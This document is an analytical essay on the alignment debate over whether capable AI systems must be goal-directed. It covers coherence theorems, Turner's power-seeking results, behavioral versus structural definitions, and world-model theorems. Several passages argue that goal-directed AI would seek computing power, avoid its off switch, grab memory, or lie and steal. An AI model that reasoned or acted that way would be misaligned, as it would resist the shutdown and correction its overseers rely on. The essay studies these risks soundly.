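In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez proposed that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating it as a maximizer of expected utility. The twitching robot doesn't meet this definition. A program could predict it by modeling the whole world, working out the consequences of every possible movement, and picking the movement with the highest utility, but a shorter program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts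 it just as well. The choice of programming language can affect the comparison, but only by a fixed amount.

Fernandez expected most systems that pass this test to seek computing power and try to survive. If you know what a system wants better than you know what it will do, you predict its behavior by imagining what you would do in its position, and you would usually want both. This applies even to a strange goal. If someone gave you an immensely detailed description of the future that the twitching robot would bring about and told you to make it happen, you wouldn't know that twitching would achieve it. You would want more computing power to work out which actions lead to that future, and to make sure that nobody switched you off first.

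Shah replied that the proposal would also count laptops as goal-directed for many people. Those without technical training often have no better way to predict their laptop than to assume it wants something, and several of his relatives talk about theirs this way. But they shouldn't conclude that their laptops will take over the world. His objection applies to the version of the test in which a system is goal-directed *for you* if treating it as having goals is your best way of predicting it. It is weaker against the version based on program length, because an engineer could write a short program that predicts a laptop without mentioning desires.

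Another commenter defended Fernandez, arguing that the test should include mice, which have goals but aren't dangerous, and that a system is more dangerous the more powerful the optimizer described by your best model of it. But the test is hard to use before a system exists. To find out whether a proposed design would be best predicted as a maximizer, you have to work out how it would behave, and once you know that, you could check directly whether it would deceive anyone.

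The AI safety researcher Alex Turner formalized the idea of a typical goal. An earlier paper by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had assumed that extra resources would let an agent get strictly more utility, and derived that the agent would take them. Turner instead drew the reward for each state of the environment at random and asked what the best policy would usually do, without assuming that resources exist.

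A small example shows how this works. An agent stands at a fork. One path leads to an off switch, where it stays forever. The other leads to a hallway with $n$ doors, and behind each door is a different place where it could stay forever. Draw a reward for each of these $n+1$ final states, independently and from the same distribution, and suppose that the agent cares so much about the long run that only its final state matters. It will go to the off switch only if that state happens to have the highest reward, so

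$$P(\text{the agent avoids the off switch}) = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With three doors the probability is 75%, and with 99 doors it is 99%. Turner proved more generally that, under most reward functions, the best policy for a sufficiently farsighted agent tends to steer toward parts of the environment from which it can reach more final states. He called this seeking power and treated acquiring resources as a special case. Some reward functions make it best to twitch or do nothing, but they are rare when rewards are random.

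Whether the theorems describe any real AI system is an empirical question. Developers don't draw rewards at random, and an assistant's developers may deliberately reward it for stopping when someone asks. Turner said that the main result also holds for other distributions, but then you don't know in advance which final states the distribution favors. He acknowledged the possible objection that real reward functions aren't drawn from his distribution, but he didn't think it mattered much because we can still learn a lot from the work about the underlying pressures.

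The result also depends on what counts as an outcome. If the machine presses left or right and then presses again, there are four possible sequences, and each can be given a random utility. Two of them begin with left, so the best sequence is equally likely to begin with either button. If pressing right first switched the machine off, there would be three sequences, two of them beginning with left. The machine would then usually avoid switching itself off, but its second press would follow no pattern. Random preferences over whole histories can therefore lead to some power-seeking without a recognizably consistent aim.

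Another gap is that the theorems describe the best policy for a given reward function, while training produces a network that did well in the situations it met. Barnett's lander earned full reward in training even though it couldn't plan a route around a ridge. Turner's result applies to a network only if the network is good at achieving its aims in situations where it has more options than it had in training.

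One reader noticed that these arguments all have the same form: maximizing expected utility leads to catastrophe if some condition X also holds. For Benson-Tilsen and Soares, X is that extra resources increase the agent's utility. For Turner, X is that the agent's reward function is typical. Shah's objection to the theorems was that people had left out X.

### Pressure to become coherent

Katja Grace, the main author of the AI Impacts page on coherence, agreed with Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that the theorems don't exclude any behavior. But she thought he was applying the wrong test, because a consideration can leave every behavior possible and still make some much more likely. She argued that coherence arguments point to incentives that push real agents toward having consistent goals.

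She began by noting that an agent's coherence depends on what it actually prefers as well as on what it does. Suppose an assistant bot buys you a gym membership for \$5 a week, then upgrades it to \$7 to add morning classes, then saves \$1 by agreeing that you will only go in the evenings. You now pay \$6 and can't attend the morning classes it added. An observer could say that the bot wanted exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it actually wants you to have a gym, a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one choice to the next, it is wasting your money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

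Grace defended the idea of preferences separate from behavior by comparing two parked cars. In the first car, a couple are happily sitting and talking. In the second, one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Neither car is moving, but you would expect the second to drive off eventually.

An agent, its designers or its training could correct its inconsistencies, or more coherent agents could outcompete it. Grace expected the corrected agent to resemble the original. If it used to accept anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on about 12, and it probably won't develop a strong preference for one exact sequence of trades. It will also waste less, just as a company would get more done under any one of three chief executives with different strategies than by rotating among them. So removing inconsistencies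 should usually make an agent pursue much the same things more forcefully, and should rarely produce anything like the twitching robot.

She didn't know how strong this pressure is. After hundreds of thousands of years, humans still aren't coherent, and they violate expected utility theory in experiments such as the Allais paradox. According to the AI Impacts page, an agent would reform itself only if it could notice the inconsistency and change its own preferences, the likely losses were large enough to be worth the trouble, and it wanted to avoid them. An agent with circular preferences could instead reason that losing money must be good, since each trade that led to the loss was an improvement.

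Some agents would face no pressure to change because they are already coherent, such as one that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days. You might still want to change that agent if you refused to pay \$13 for a red ball and it then bought you one for \$15 because it was Tuesday, but that pressure comes from your preferences. A commenter added that an agent could also adopt a simple fix for one particular money pump and leave its other inconsistencies alone.

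In the discussion under Grace's post, Ngo objected that she hadn't explained what the internal preferences are. She came closest in a footnote, which described a tendency to produce actions that favor some outcomes over others in a range of circumstances. That definition is based on behavior, so Ngo thought it was open to the same criticism as before. He compared utility to the health points in a video game. You can prove theorems about health points, and they are obviously related to health, but you wouldn't design an artificial liver by trying to maximize its health points.

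Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, liked the analogy but drew the opposite conclusion from it. He argued that it would be a great advance in medicine if someone proved that the best way to sort injured patients involves a number that drops by similar amounts for similar wounds, with death at zero, even if nobody had defined "wound". Ngo agreed that doctors could use such a number to decide whom to treat first. He still thought it would mislead anyone who had to build an organ, and he saw AI designers as being in that position. The analogy favors Grace more than Ngo allowed on whether AI systems will drift toward consistent goals, since a rough measure can be enough to predict a trend. But Ngo was right that we can't tell which systems the trend applies to until someone defines what a preference inside a network is.

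Shah replied that Grace had assumed the part he was questioning. Her argument starts with an agent that cares about something, and he agreed that such an agent may come to pursue it more consistently. But he had been asking why an intelligent system must care about anything at all. He didn't find it obvious that a superintelligent expert system would, and he questioned whether GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, did.

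After some discussion, Grace and Shah agreed on most of this. Grace described a range from no goals to strong goals, with a force that pulls systems toward the strong end. The force is probably absent in systems with no goals, and nobody knows how strong it is elsewhere. Shah accepted this description. Another commenter suggested that Shah replace "imply" in his post's title with "entail", because "imply" often means "make likely" in ordinary speech, and the title now uses "entail".

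### Training that grades outcomes

Grace's argument needs a system that already cares about something, and training could produce one. In January 2019 Shah doubted that reinforcement learning would do so. In theory, the method looks for the policy that earns the most reward over the long run, but he observed that agents of the time repeated what had worked before and usually failed outside the situations they had trained on. They also trained in episodes, so he expected them not to pursue goals beyond the end of the current episode. To train an AI chief executive this way, you would have to let it run company after company from beginning to end.

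One commenter questioned the point about episodes, arguing that a network that has learned that X leads to reward may not have learned to ignore X in later episodes. Shah replied that a network that spent one episode saving money for the next would earn less reward, so training would select against it. That is true when saving lowers the network's reward. If a network can help its future self without losing reward, training won't select against it.

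About a year later, replying to Kosoy's review, Shah said he now thought powerful AI systems were more likely to be goal-directed than he had before, though his view of the theorems stayed the same. When he wrote the posts, he had thought that simply scaling up deep reinforcement learning wouldn't lead to general AI. He now thought this was more likely to work, but added that it still wasn't clear that such training produces goal-directed systems.

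In a 2026 comment under Shah's original post, Yudkowsky argued that grading later outcomes, as this kind of training does, removes preferences for going in circles. Suppose a delivery robot earns 100 points for each parcel and loses a point for every minute it takes. If it likes to drive a ten-minute loop, it loses 10 points each time, and training will remove that preference. But training may leave a preference for left turns in place when the left-hand route is equally quick. Yudkowsky was right that Shah's stranger utility functions would rarely survive such training, because most of them would lower the score. But we can only conclude from the grading that the robot delivers parcels efficiently. It might want parcels to arrive, or want points, or have a large set of good driving habits.

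The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answered him in a comment. Byrnes accepted that developers will keep using reinforcement learning on long tasks whose results can be checked automatically, and that this selects for agents that are good at bringing about outcomes. But he considered this a prediction about developers, and said that people had always used the term "coherence arguments" only for the other half of Yudkowsky's case, the claim that such agents will act like expected utility maximizers. Another commenter objected that the term had always covered a wide range of arguments, including Yudkowsky's.

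The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which Yudkowsky had cited as evidence, supports the claim that current training can produce agents that work effectively toward a result. Shah expected less of reinforcement learning in 2019. The break-in is weaker evidence about what such agents care about once a task is over.

Byrnes strongly expects future AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that artificial superintelligence will lie and steal whenever this serves its goals, unless someone invents a technique to prevent it. An imaginary optimist in the essay objects that neither humans nor large language models behave this way. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* describes the same dispute as a clash of cultures. One side accuses the other of abstract theorizing,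 and the accused side replies that the future may not resemble the present.

Even so, Byrnes thought that Yudkowsky's past writing had tended to assume, without argument, that AI systems would care about outcomes. No theorem guarantees this, which Byrnes considered important for people trying to make AI safe, because a system that cared about outcomes and also about something else, such as following its users' instructions, might not seek power in the usual way. A commenter on another of Byrnes's posts, *Foom and doom 2 technical alignment is hard*, doubted that he was reading Yudkowsky correctly. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky had never said that all of a superintelligent system's preferences would be about future outcomes, and might well accept a mixture.

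Selection by outcomes could even lead a system to seek power without representing it as a goal. A commenter on Shah's post had observed that superhuman chess programs don't shut down other programs on the computer to get more memory, although this would help them win. Someone else replied by imagining that AlphaZero learns to do this by accident. Early in a game, its search considers so many positions that the computer runs out of memory, and the operating system closes other programs. The search can then use the freed memory, the program plays better, and training reinforces searching widely at the start. The first commenter answered that a programmer could prevent this by limiting the program's memory, and would discover the problem by reading the code, not by proving theorems about goals. In this story, AlphaZero has no representation of the other programs and its only stored objective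 is to win at chess, yet an observer would see it repeatedly take resources and use them to win.

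## Whether goal-directedness lies in behavior or in internal structure

An AlphaZero that learned by accident to free up memory may or may not have the goal of gaining resources, depending on whether goals are defined by what a system does or by how it works out what to do. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Adam Shimi argued for the behavioral definition. Under that definition, two systems that act alike on every possible input are equally goal-directed, but under a structural definition, such as the 2019 definition of an optimizer, they may not be.

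### Shimi's argument and Wentworth's objection

Shimi began with two questions that Shah had raised: whether AI systems must be goal-directed, and whether making them less so would make them safer. Answering them requires using goal-directedness to predict how competitive and how safe a system will be. Both depend only on what the system does, so Shimi concluded that goal-directedness should depend only on behavior too. Otherwise two systems could act alike, and so be equally safe, while differing in goal-directedness, and the prediction would fail.

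Shimi noted that this assumes different degrees of goal-directedness always go with different degrees of safety. If instead every system above 0.7 on some scale were equally dangerous, goal-directedness would still correctly predict that systems at 0.8 and 0.9 are equally unsafe. He found the assumption plausible because safety seemed to vary so much with goal-directedness.

John Wentworth, who was then working on a formal theory of abstraction, thought the argument had the wrong form. He thought that goal-directedness causes behavior, which in turn causes harm, and that we don't have to define a cause by its effects. Similarly, whether a suitcase fits under an airplane seat depends only on its size, but if you know that a brand makes only small suitcases, you can predict from the brand whether the suitcase fits, even though brand isn't a kind of size.

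He also rejected the assumption about safety, arguing that goal-directedness is enough to make a misaligned system dangerous but that a system can be dangerous without it. Nuclear weapons are dangerous without having goals, and an AI system could similarly make large, irreversible changes too quickly for anyone to stop it. His other objection was that researchers need the concept for humans first, because alignment is about building AI that does what people want. A theory therefore has to explain what it means for a person to want something, and he found it much less clear that behavior alone could explain this.

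Shimi accepted all of these criticisms except the one about humans. He had thought his opponents were claiming that something other than behavior matters, but now understood them to be saying that you may have to look inside a system to specify *which* behavior matters. He still disagreed, but said he had no conclusive arguments. He first answered the criticism about humans by saying that his questions were about AI, and Wentworth suggested that he find another name for the property he was studying. Shimi then admitted that many of his examples and intuitions came from people, though he expected to learn more from simpler systems.

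Another commenter raised the problem behind Shah's construction, that behavior alone is compatible with any goal. Shimi answered that his approach did make a further assumption, because it took the intentional stance toward the system. That avoids the problem, but behavior no longer settles the question by itself, because the observer also needs a view of what beliefs and goals usually look like.

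### Ngo's objection

Ngo argued that people already think about goal-directedness in terms of both behavior and cognition, and that these are two levels of description of the same thing. He used "cognition" to mean a fairly abstract account of what happens inside a system, well above the level of its source code. He saw no reason to treat the cognitive description as less legitimate, since we are much better at reasoning about beings with intentions than at sorting behaviors into abstract categories.

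His example was AlphaGo. The full program searches through many possible games and picks moves that do well in a lot of them. One of its components, the value network, plays Go very well by itself without searching. This difference would be hard to detect from their moves, but knowing about it is very useful for predicting how each will handle a position that nobody has seen it play.

Shimi agreed that examining a system's internals was the only practical way to find out how goal-directed it is. He compared goal-directedness to anger. If you only want to know whether an angry person will punch you, you care only about their behavior, and facts about their state of mind are a way to predict it. After talking with Hubinger, he thought Ngo might agree that behavior is what matters, and might be claiming only that nobody can extract the relevant facts from behavior without assumptions about cognition.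 Shimi still disagreed with that claim, but considered his own case far less settled than he had assumed.

About a year later he restated his view, partly because he thought his earlier posts had made him sound like a behaviorist who wanted to do without mental concepts. He wrote that people who worry about goal-directed AI have a range of behaviors in mind, but nobody can yet say whether a given behavior belongs to it. Anyone who prefers a structural definition also needs to know the range, because they will want a structure that produces those behaviors. He acknowledged that researchers would have to try something else if the range proved impossible to describe formally, but he had seen no convincing argument that it was. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, were more pessimistic. They identified problems both with inferring goals from behavior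 and with looking for them in a model's internal states, and concluded that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

### Two robots with the same outputs

Commenters on a report that Ngo published in 2020 discussed two systems that give identical outputs, one that searches and one that is a giant lookup table.

For a small version of the example, imagine two robots that deliver parcels in a town with 25 crossings. The first robot computes the shortest route before every step. The second looks up each step in a table. An engineer made the table by running the same route-finding program in advance for all 600 pairs of a starting point and a different destination, and storing the first step of each route. The robots make the same moves on every delivery. Only the first robot is an optimizer by the 2019 definition, but the two seem equally goal-directed by Shimi's standard.

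Then the town closes a street. The first robot finds a way around, while the second drives up to the barrier and stops. So the two had behaved the same only on the inputs that had come up. To make them agree on every map, the engineer would have to add the state of the streets to the table. The town has 40 stretches of street, each open or closed, which gives $2^{40}$ possible maps, or about 1.1 trillion. With 600 pairs for each map, the table would need about 660 trillion entries.

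Both sides can use this result. Shimi can say that behavior across all possible inputs distinguishes the robots an engineer could build. Ngo can answer that nobody will observe 660 trillion cases, and that anyone who knows that only one robot searches can predict the failure at the barrier.

Ngo doubted that two generally intelligent systems could behave identically without doing basically the same thinking, unless one of them used an infinite lookup table. He thought that case was too far from anything we might encounter to shape an everyday concept. He compared objecting on those grounds to telling a rocket engineer that "length" is a bad concept because a rocket engine and a door handle would be equally long at the speed of light.

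The AI researcher Adam Gleave also argued for judging systems by their behavior, and Ngo replied that explaining a failure requires a hypothesis about cognition. For example, the robot at the barrier may have a table that leaves out closures, or a broken sensor. If its table is incomplete, it will fail at the next closed street as well, and new sensors won't help. You could test both hypotheses by watching the robot in further situations, but you need them to know which situations to try.

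Tallinn's bitcoin miner and plain hasher show the reverse, since their mechanisms are similar but their behavior differs. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* borrows an example from the theory of computation. A nondeterministic automaton is an abstract machine that may have several possible next states at each step, while a deterministic one has exactly one. A deterministic machine that emulates a nondeterministic one counts as nondeterministic by its behavior and deterministic by its mechanism. Computer scientists use both descriptions without having to decide which is the real one.

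How seriously to take the table also depends on how big it would have to be. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* derives a lower limit. If a table contains $N$ entries, counting inputs and outputs together, and all of them are different, then even the most efficient encoding needs at least

$$N \log_2 N \text{ bits}$$

Suppose a 10,000-bit program gives the right answer for 512 inputs. A table would need 1,024 entries of 10 bits each, or 10,240 bits, so the program can't be a table. A language model is similarly much smaller than the set of sentences you could give it. One commenter thought it hardly mattered whether a program was a table, since almost all real programs mix stored answers with computation, and that it mattered more which algorithm they use. The post's author largely agreed, but pointed out that a table must fail somewhere outside the inputs it stores.

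*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) makes a similar argument about new goals. A system that relies on a table can only interpolate naively between entries when it gets a kind of goal that isn't in the table. Real networks that do better must contain something else, but it need not be search. Barnett's lander, for example, covers every possible view of the ground with three rules.

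### Ngo's six traits

In his September 2020 report, *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo explained why he wanted a definition based on cognition. He thought definitions based on utility functions were too broad, for the reasons he and Shah had given. The intentional stance works well when you already know what goals a system is likely to have, as with a chess computer, but a network with a trillion parameters may be very different from anything we have experience with. Neither approach allows for a system that tries to achieve something but does it badly. Ngo considered the 2019 definition a promising start, but he found "explicitly represented" hard to interpret and objected that the definition doesn't distinguish gradient descent, which improves its solution in small local steps, from a person making plans.

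He proposed six traits instead, each of which a system can have to any degree:

- Self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behavior affects the world.
- Planning: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of actions, including long ones.
- Consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- Scale: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or far in the future.
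- Coherence: the whole system works toward the plan it judges best.
- Flexibility: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

Ngo didn't claim that the list was complete or precise. He found it useful partly because it shows how many ways a system can fall short of goal-directedness. A model trained on abstract data about the world might understand physics extremely well without including itself in its model of the world. A question-answering system might make only plans of a fixed type, such as solving one subproblem and then the next.

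A calculator probably has none of the traits. A GPS navigator is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around congested roads, and it may have slight traces of some others. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to various degrees. Humans can make long and sophisticated plans but don't always do so. They often follow rules regardless of the outcome, and they lack coherence when they are internally conflicted or their goals change a lot over time. Some care about the whole world, or about what happens centuries from now, although evolution never selected for this. Ngo took this as a reason to worry that AI systems could develop large-scale goals from small-scale training.

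Whether a goal is large-scale depends partly on how the agent thinks about it. Suppose you want a coffee. Ordering ten would slightly increase the chance that at least one arrives. You probably won't, perhaps because you are thinking "get a coffee" and not "maximize the probability that I have a coffee". Ngo thought that an AI system could have its goals in either form, and he was uncertain which form training would produce. Two systems that had only ever ordered one coffee could therefore act differently if they had far more options. This example favors a structural account, although the difference would eventually also show up in behavior.

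Shimi commented that the first three traits together implicitly describe an optimizer, since a system that ranks plans by the value of their outcomes needs some criterion for ranking them. Ngo said that his account relied more on the system representing the value of its choices than on an explicit objective, and that he didn't know how much of an improvement this was. Shimi worried that the list hid the problem without solving it, while the 2019 definition at least left it visible.

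He also questioned whether a goal-directed system had to keep the same goal forever, and whether a limit on the plans it considers makes it less goal-directed or just makes deception harder. Ngo answered that a goal has to last longer than a few minutes, and that a system counts as goal-directed if it scores highly on most of the traits. He thought people are less goal-directed if they only consider doing what they have seen others do.

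The traits are easier than a yes-or-no definition to apply to a half-formed agent, but Ngo gave no way to score them or combine the scores. Anyone checking a particular network for these traits still has to choose between observing its behavior and examining its internal structure.

### Does agent-like behavior imply agent-like architecture?

If goal-directed behavior could come only from a certain kind of internal structure, the choice between the two definitions would matter much less. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of agents, asked in August 2019 whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* lists the main attempts since then to answer his question.

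Garrabrant said that the question wasn't well specified, and that part of the work was to find definitions that make the answer "yes" without making it trivial. Defining agent-like behavior as whatever only an agent-like architecture can produce, for example, would leave nothing to prove. He suggested that one could define an agent-like architecture as something that has a model of the world and a goal, and searches for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

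He didn't regard the lookup table as a direct counterexample. Somebody had to fill it in, and perhaps the only way to find the right entries is to run something that searches, as the engineer did for the second robot. So he looked for the architecture in the program, in the history that produced it, or in the process that brought it to your attention.

A commenter asked about the digger wasp, which repeats a fixed routine. Perhaps the wasp is only part of an agent, and evolution did the searching. Garrabrant wanted his definition to include evolution. He also thought there might be a limit to how agent-like an organism's behavior can get this way before the organism has to do its own searching.

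With a definition that broad, the answer could be "yes" even for a trained network that does no searching, because gradient descent searched for its parameters. Garrabrant's broad version therefore does little to help someone tell whether a given network is a mesa-optimizer. His suggestion of a limit is more relevant because it resembles Hubinger's guess that dangerous capabilities require optimization inside the system.

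In 2024 Alex Altair, an agent foundations researcher, described a narrower version of the question in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. His working hypothesis was that an agent's structure has three parts: a model of the world that it updates from observations, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their results, and a representation of values that picks the best result. He asked whether the programs in a given class that perform well across many environments must have these parts, at least approximately. Ideally, one could calculate the minimum amount of agent structure in a network from its size, how long it ran and how well it performed.

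The environments have to be varied enough for this to work. If they are all mazes without loops, a program that always keeps to the left wall will solve them all, and nobody would call it an agent. The surviving programs would also include lookup tables, so Altair proposed either limiting program length or adding environments that a table doesn't cover. He emphasized that he had no theorem or even a conjecture, because he hadn't yet defined most of the terms, and that agent structure might turn out to be formally undecidable.

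Dovetail's research summary *Agent structure problem* still calls the question of whether agent-like behavior requires agent-like structure "pre-formal". It says either answer would be useful. If the behavior does require the structure, performance tests would give some evidence of how agent-like a system is internally. If it doesn't, some systems could perform reliably in a wide range of environments without being agents, and Dovetail expects these to be less dangerous. That expectation assumes the danger comes from the structure, which Barnett and Shah had disputed.

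### Theorems about world models

Researchers have made more progress on one of Altair's three parts, the model of the world. An early attempt was the good regulator theorem of 1970. It shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible responds to each state in a fixed way, which can include giving the same response to every state. This is much weaker than the claim people often cite it to prove, that anything that controls a system must be a model of that system.

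Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a stronger result in 2024. An agent that adapts well to a sufficiently wide range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains the idea with a choice between two treatments. A hidden variable determines which treatment works, and an experimenter sets the probability $\alpha$ that it favors treatment A. Suppose A cures a fraction $p$ of the patients it suits, B cures a fraction $q$ of the patients it suits, and neither helps anyone else. An optimal agent switches from B to A at the value $\alpha^*$ where

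$$\alpha^* p = (1-\alpha^*)\, q$$

If the agent switches at 0.6, it is acting as if A were two-thirds as effective as B. The experimenter has learned something about the agent's model of medicine just by observing its choices. The theorem extends this method to whole causal models. It assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its score, so the agent never needs to reason through a chain of consequences.

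*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) removed that restriction and considered agents that pursue goals over many steps. For example, suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. You tell it to either press a left button and then have the door open on at most $k$ of its next ten pushes, or press a right button and then have the door open on more than $k$. The robot has to choose a button first, and afterward it can only push the door.

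With $k=6$, the right button is the better bet, because the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times. With $k=7$, the left button is better, with a 62% chance of winning. If you ask the robot to choose for each value of $k$ and note where its choice changes, you find that it expects about seven openings in ten, which tells you how the door behaves without your having to touch it.

Richens and colleagues proved that you can do this for every action in every state. Let $P$ be the true probability of some transition and $\hat{P}$ the estimate from the agent's choices. Then

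$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $n$ is the largest number of subgoals the agent can pursue in sequence, and $\delta$ is the largest fraction by which its probability of success falls short of the best possible. For the sticky door, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$ must give you an estimate within about 0.07 of the truth. With $n = 10{,}001$, the error is at most 0.007.

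The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and with probabilities that never change. The agent sees the whole state, never acts at random, and accepts any goal of the required kind. The theorem also requires some competence at every goal, which is more than the proof needs, and the researchers tested agents that didn't meet this requirement. They trained the agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the models recovered from their choices were still accurate on average, and these models improved as the agents learned to handle longer sequences.

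A second theorem covers agents that care only about the next state. These agents can be optimal without a world model, and no procedure can extract one from them. So the first theorem applies to agents that pursue goals over several steps, which are also the ones people worry about.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't settle the dispute between Shimi and his critics, because the procedure for recovering a world model uses only the agent's choices, not its internal structure. A lookup table that passed the same tests would "contain" a world model in the same sense. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem also assumes that somebody gives the agent its goals as instructions, so it doesn't show whether a trained network has a goal of its own or represents one.

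Within those limits, the theorem avoids the emptiness Shah found in coherence theorems because it relies on competence at particular tasks, not just consistency. A program that acts completely at random doesn't pass the tests, so you can't recover the sticky door from it.

Two papers relax the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize and don't see the whole state, so an agent can't avoid learning about its world by acting partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only good performance on average, rather than competence at every goal. Suppose one side of a bet wins 80% of the time and the other 20%. An agent whose success rate is within 3% of the best possible can pick the wrong side at most 4% of the time, so its choices reveal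 which side it considers more likely.

Nayebi also showed that such agents need memory. If the robot saw someone lock the door an hour ago, the door may look the same now as it would unlocked. To bet well on whether a push will open it, the robot must be in a different internal state than if nobody had locked it. This conclusion is about the inside of the agent, but it is modest, since a table indexed by everything the robot has ever seen would satisfy it. Nayebi stressed that the tasks determine which structure an agent needs, and that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must track a distinction its goals never test.

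A theorem about an agent's mechanism has to assume something about how the agent works. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* assumes that it is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states that reads its history and its goal one symbol at a time. The environment grows in layers, each adding new states and goals. A lookup table eventually runs out of entries and falls back on a single default action. So if a machine's total success grows faster than that of any machine that always takes the same action, it can't be a lookup table. The post proves that such a machine must contain at least two separate loops in its internal states, each leading to a different action, which let it treat infinitely many situations alike. Its author considers this far from showing that the machine is an agent, since a machine that goes left whenever its input ends in 0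 and right whenever it ends in 1 already has both loops.

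## The lack of a precise test, and attempts to supply one

To prove that goal-directed behavior requires some internal structure, you have to say which behavior is goal-directed. When the debate began, nobody could do this precisely. Shah admitted that he had let "fuzzy intuitions" define the category. Daniel Filan accepted Shah's argument about the coherence theorems but wrote in a review that a better definition of goal-directedness would make him much less confused about the topic.

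Shah's rough rule was that an agent is goal-directed if it searches over actions and picks the one that does best on some measure of goodness, but he didn't think the rule was right. A program that searches for actions whose names begin with the letter A would satisfy it, yet doesn't seem to have a goal. Many humans do have goals, although nobody has found one stored in the brain. In cases like these, Shah relied on intuition.

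His argument about the theorems doesn't need a precise definition, but the lack of a test weakens his suggestion that researchers look for less goal-directed designs. A developer who built one would have no agreed way to show that it was less goal-directed than a rival's.

### Disagreements that nobody could settle

One observer might describe a thermostat as a switch that turns on the heating whenever the room is colder than the setting. Another might say that it aims to keep the room at the set temperature. Both descriptions predict the same behavior, and neither observer can point to a fact that the other has missed. Similarly, one person can call Barnett's lander a list of rules about red ground, and another can call it an agent that wants to reach red ground. If a company claimed that its AI system was safe because it had no goals, and a critic thought it did have goals, neither could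 point to a fact that the other had missed.

The intentional stance seems to offer a test, which is whether assuming a goal helps you predict what the system does. Ngo objected in *AGI safety from first principles* that this works only if you already know which goals are likely. We know roughly what people want and how they pursue it, but a theory of goal-directedness can't be based on the assumption that this knowledge extends to an artificial network, because the theory was supposed to establish whether it does.

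People also adopt the stance so easily that their impressions are weak evidence. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords and rephrasing what users had typed, and Weizenbaum was surprised by how quickly they became attached to it. But when other researchers asked people to explain a humanoid robot's actions, the participants slightly favored mechanical explanations.

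Defenders of the 2019 definition had no better test. Hubinger and colleagues had conceded that they had no general, precise definition of an optimizer, and Ngo asked what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. Even a complete wiring diagram of a brain would not have settled the argument between Barnett and Wei Dai, because they would still have had to agree on what counts as an explicit objective in the wiring. The lack of a precise test was therefore a reason to be cautious about claims that used either "optimizer" or "goal-directed", and not a reason to prefer the first term.

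### Agents and devices

One attempt to turn the intentional stance into a calculation came out several months before Shah's posts. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two kinds of explanation for the same behavior. A device explanation says directly how the system responds to each thing it observes. An agent explanation names a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. The observer starts out giving each kind a probability of one half, and Bayes' rule then gives

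$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Here $M_g$ is the average probability of the observed actions under the agent explanations, and $M_d$ is the same average for the device explanations.

The test case was a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. The agent explanations had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device explanations could use only the triangle's last move and the type of square in front of it, which gives 24 situations with four possible responses to each, or about 280 trillion sets of rules. Both kinds of explanation allowed for some mistakes.

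Suppose the triangle takes ten steps up a corridor toward the red balloon, and each step is the single best one for reaching it and leads away from the other three balloons. Under the paper's formulas, the agent side gives these steps a probability of $\frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{11} = \frac{1}{44}$. The $\frac{1}{4}$ reflects that red is one of four possible goals, and the $\frac{1}{11}$ comes from averaging over all possible rates of mistakes. The device side needs only the rule "keep going up while the way ahead is clear", and gives the steps a probability of $\frac{1}{286}$. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore 87%.

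Now suppose the path to the balloon leads through an opening on the right, and the triangle turns into it after five steps even though the way ahead is still clear. Nothing in front of the triangle explains the turn, so the device side's probability drops to $\frac{1}{17{,}640}$. The agent side's probability stays the same, because the turn is still the best step toward the balloon. The probability that the triangle is an agent rises to 99.8%.

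Orseau and colleagues tried the method on several longer paths. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was over 200 million times more probable. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was about 940 times more probable. The agent explanation was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, so the method doesn't require an agent to reach its goal efficiently. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, because a rule about turning is a simpler explanation than a desire to avoid walls. Random movement got a 92% probability of being a device, although neither explanation fit it well.

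This method partly answers the complaint that nothing could settle a disagreement, because two observers who accept the same list of explanations must reach the same probability. For a thermostat, the mechanical description and the goal are about equally simple, so the probability would be near one half, and the two observers would learn why they couldn't agree. The method also doesn't require internal search. Orseau and colleagues gave the example of AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go well without searching. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

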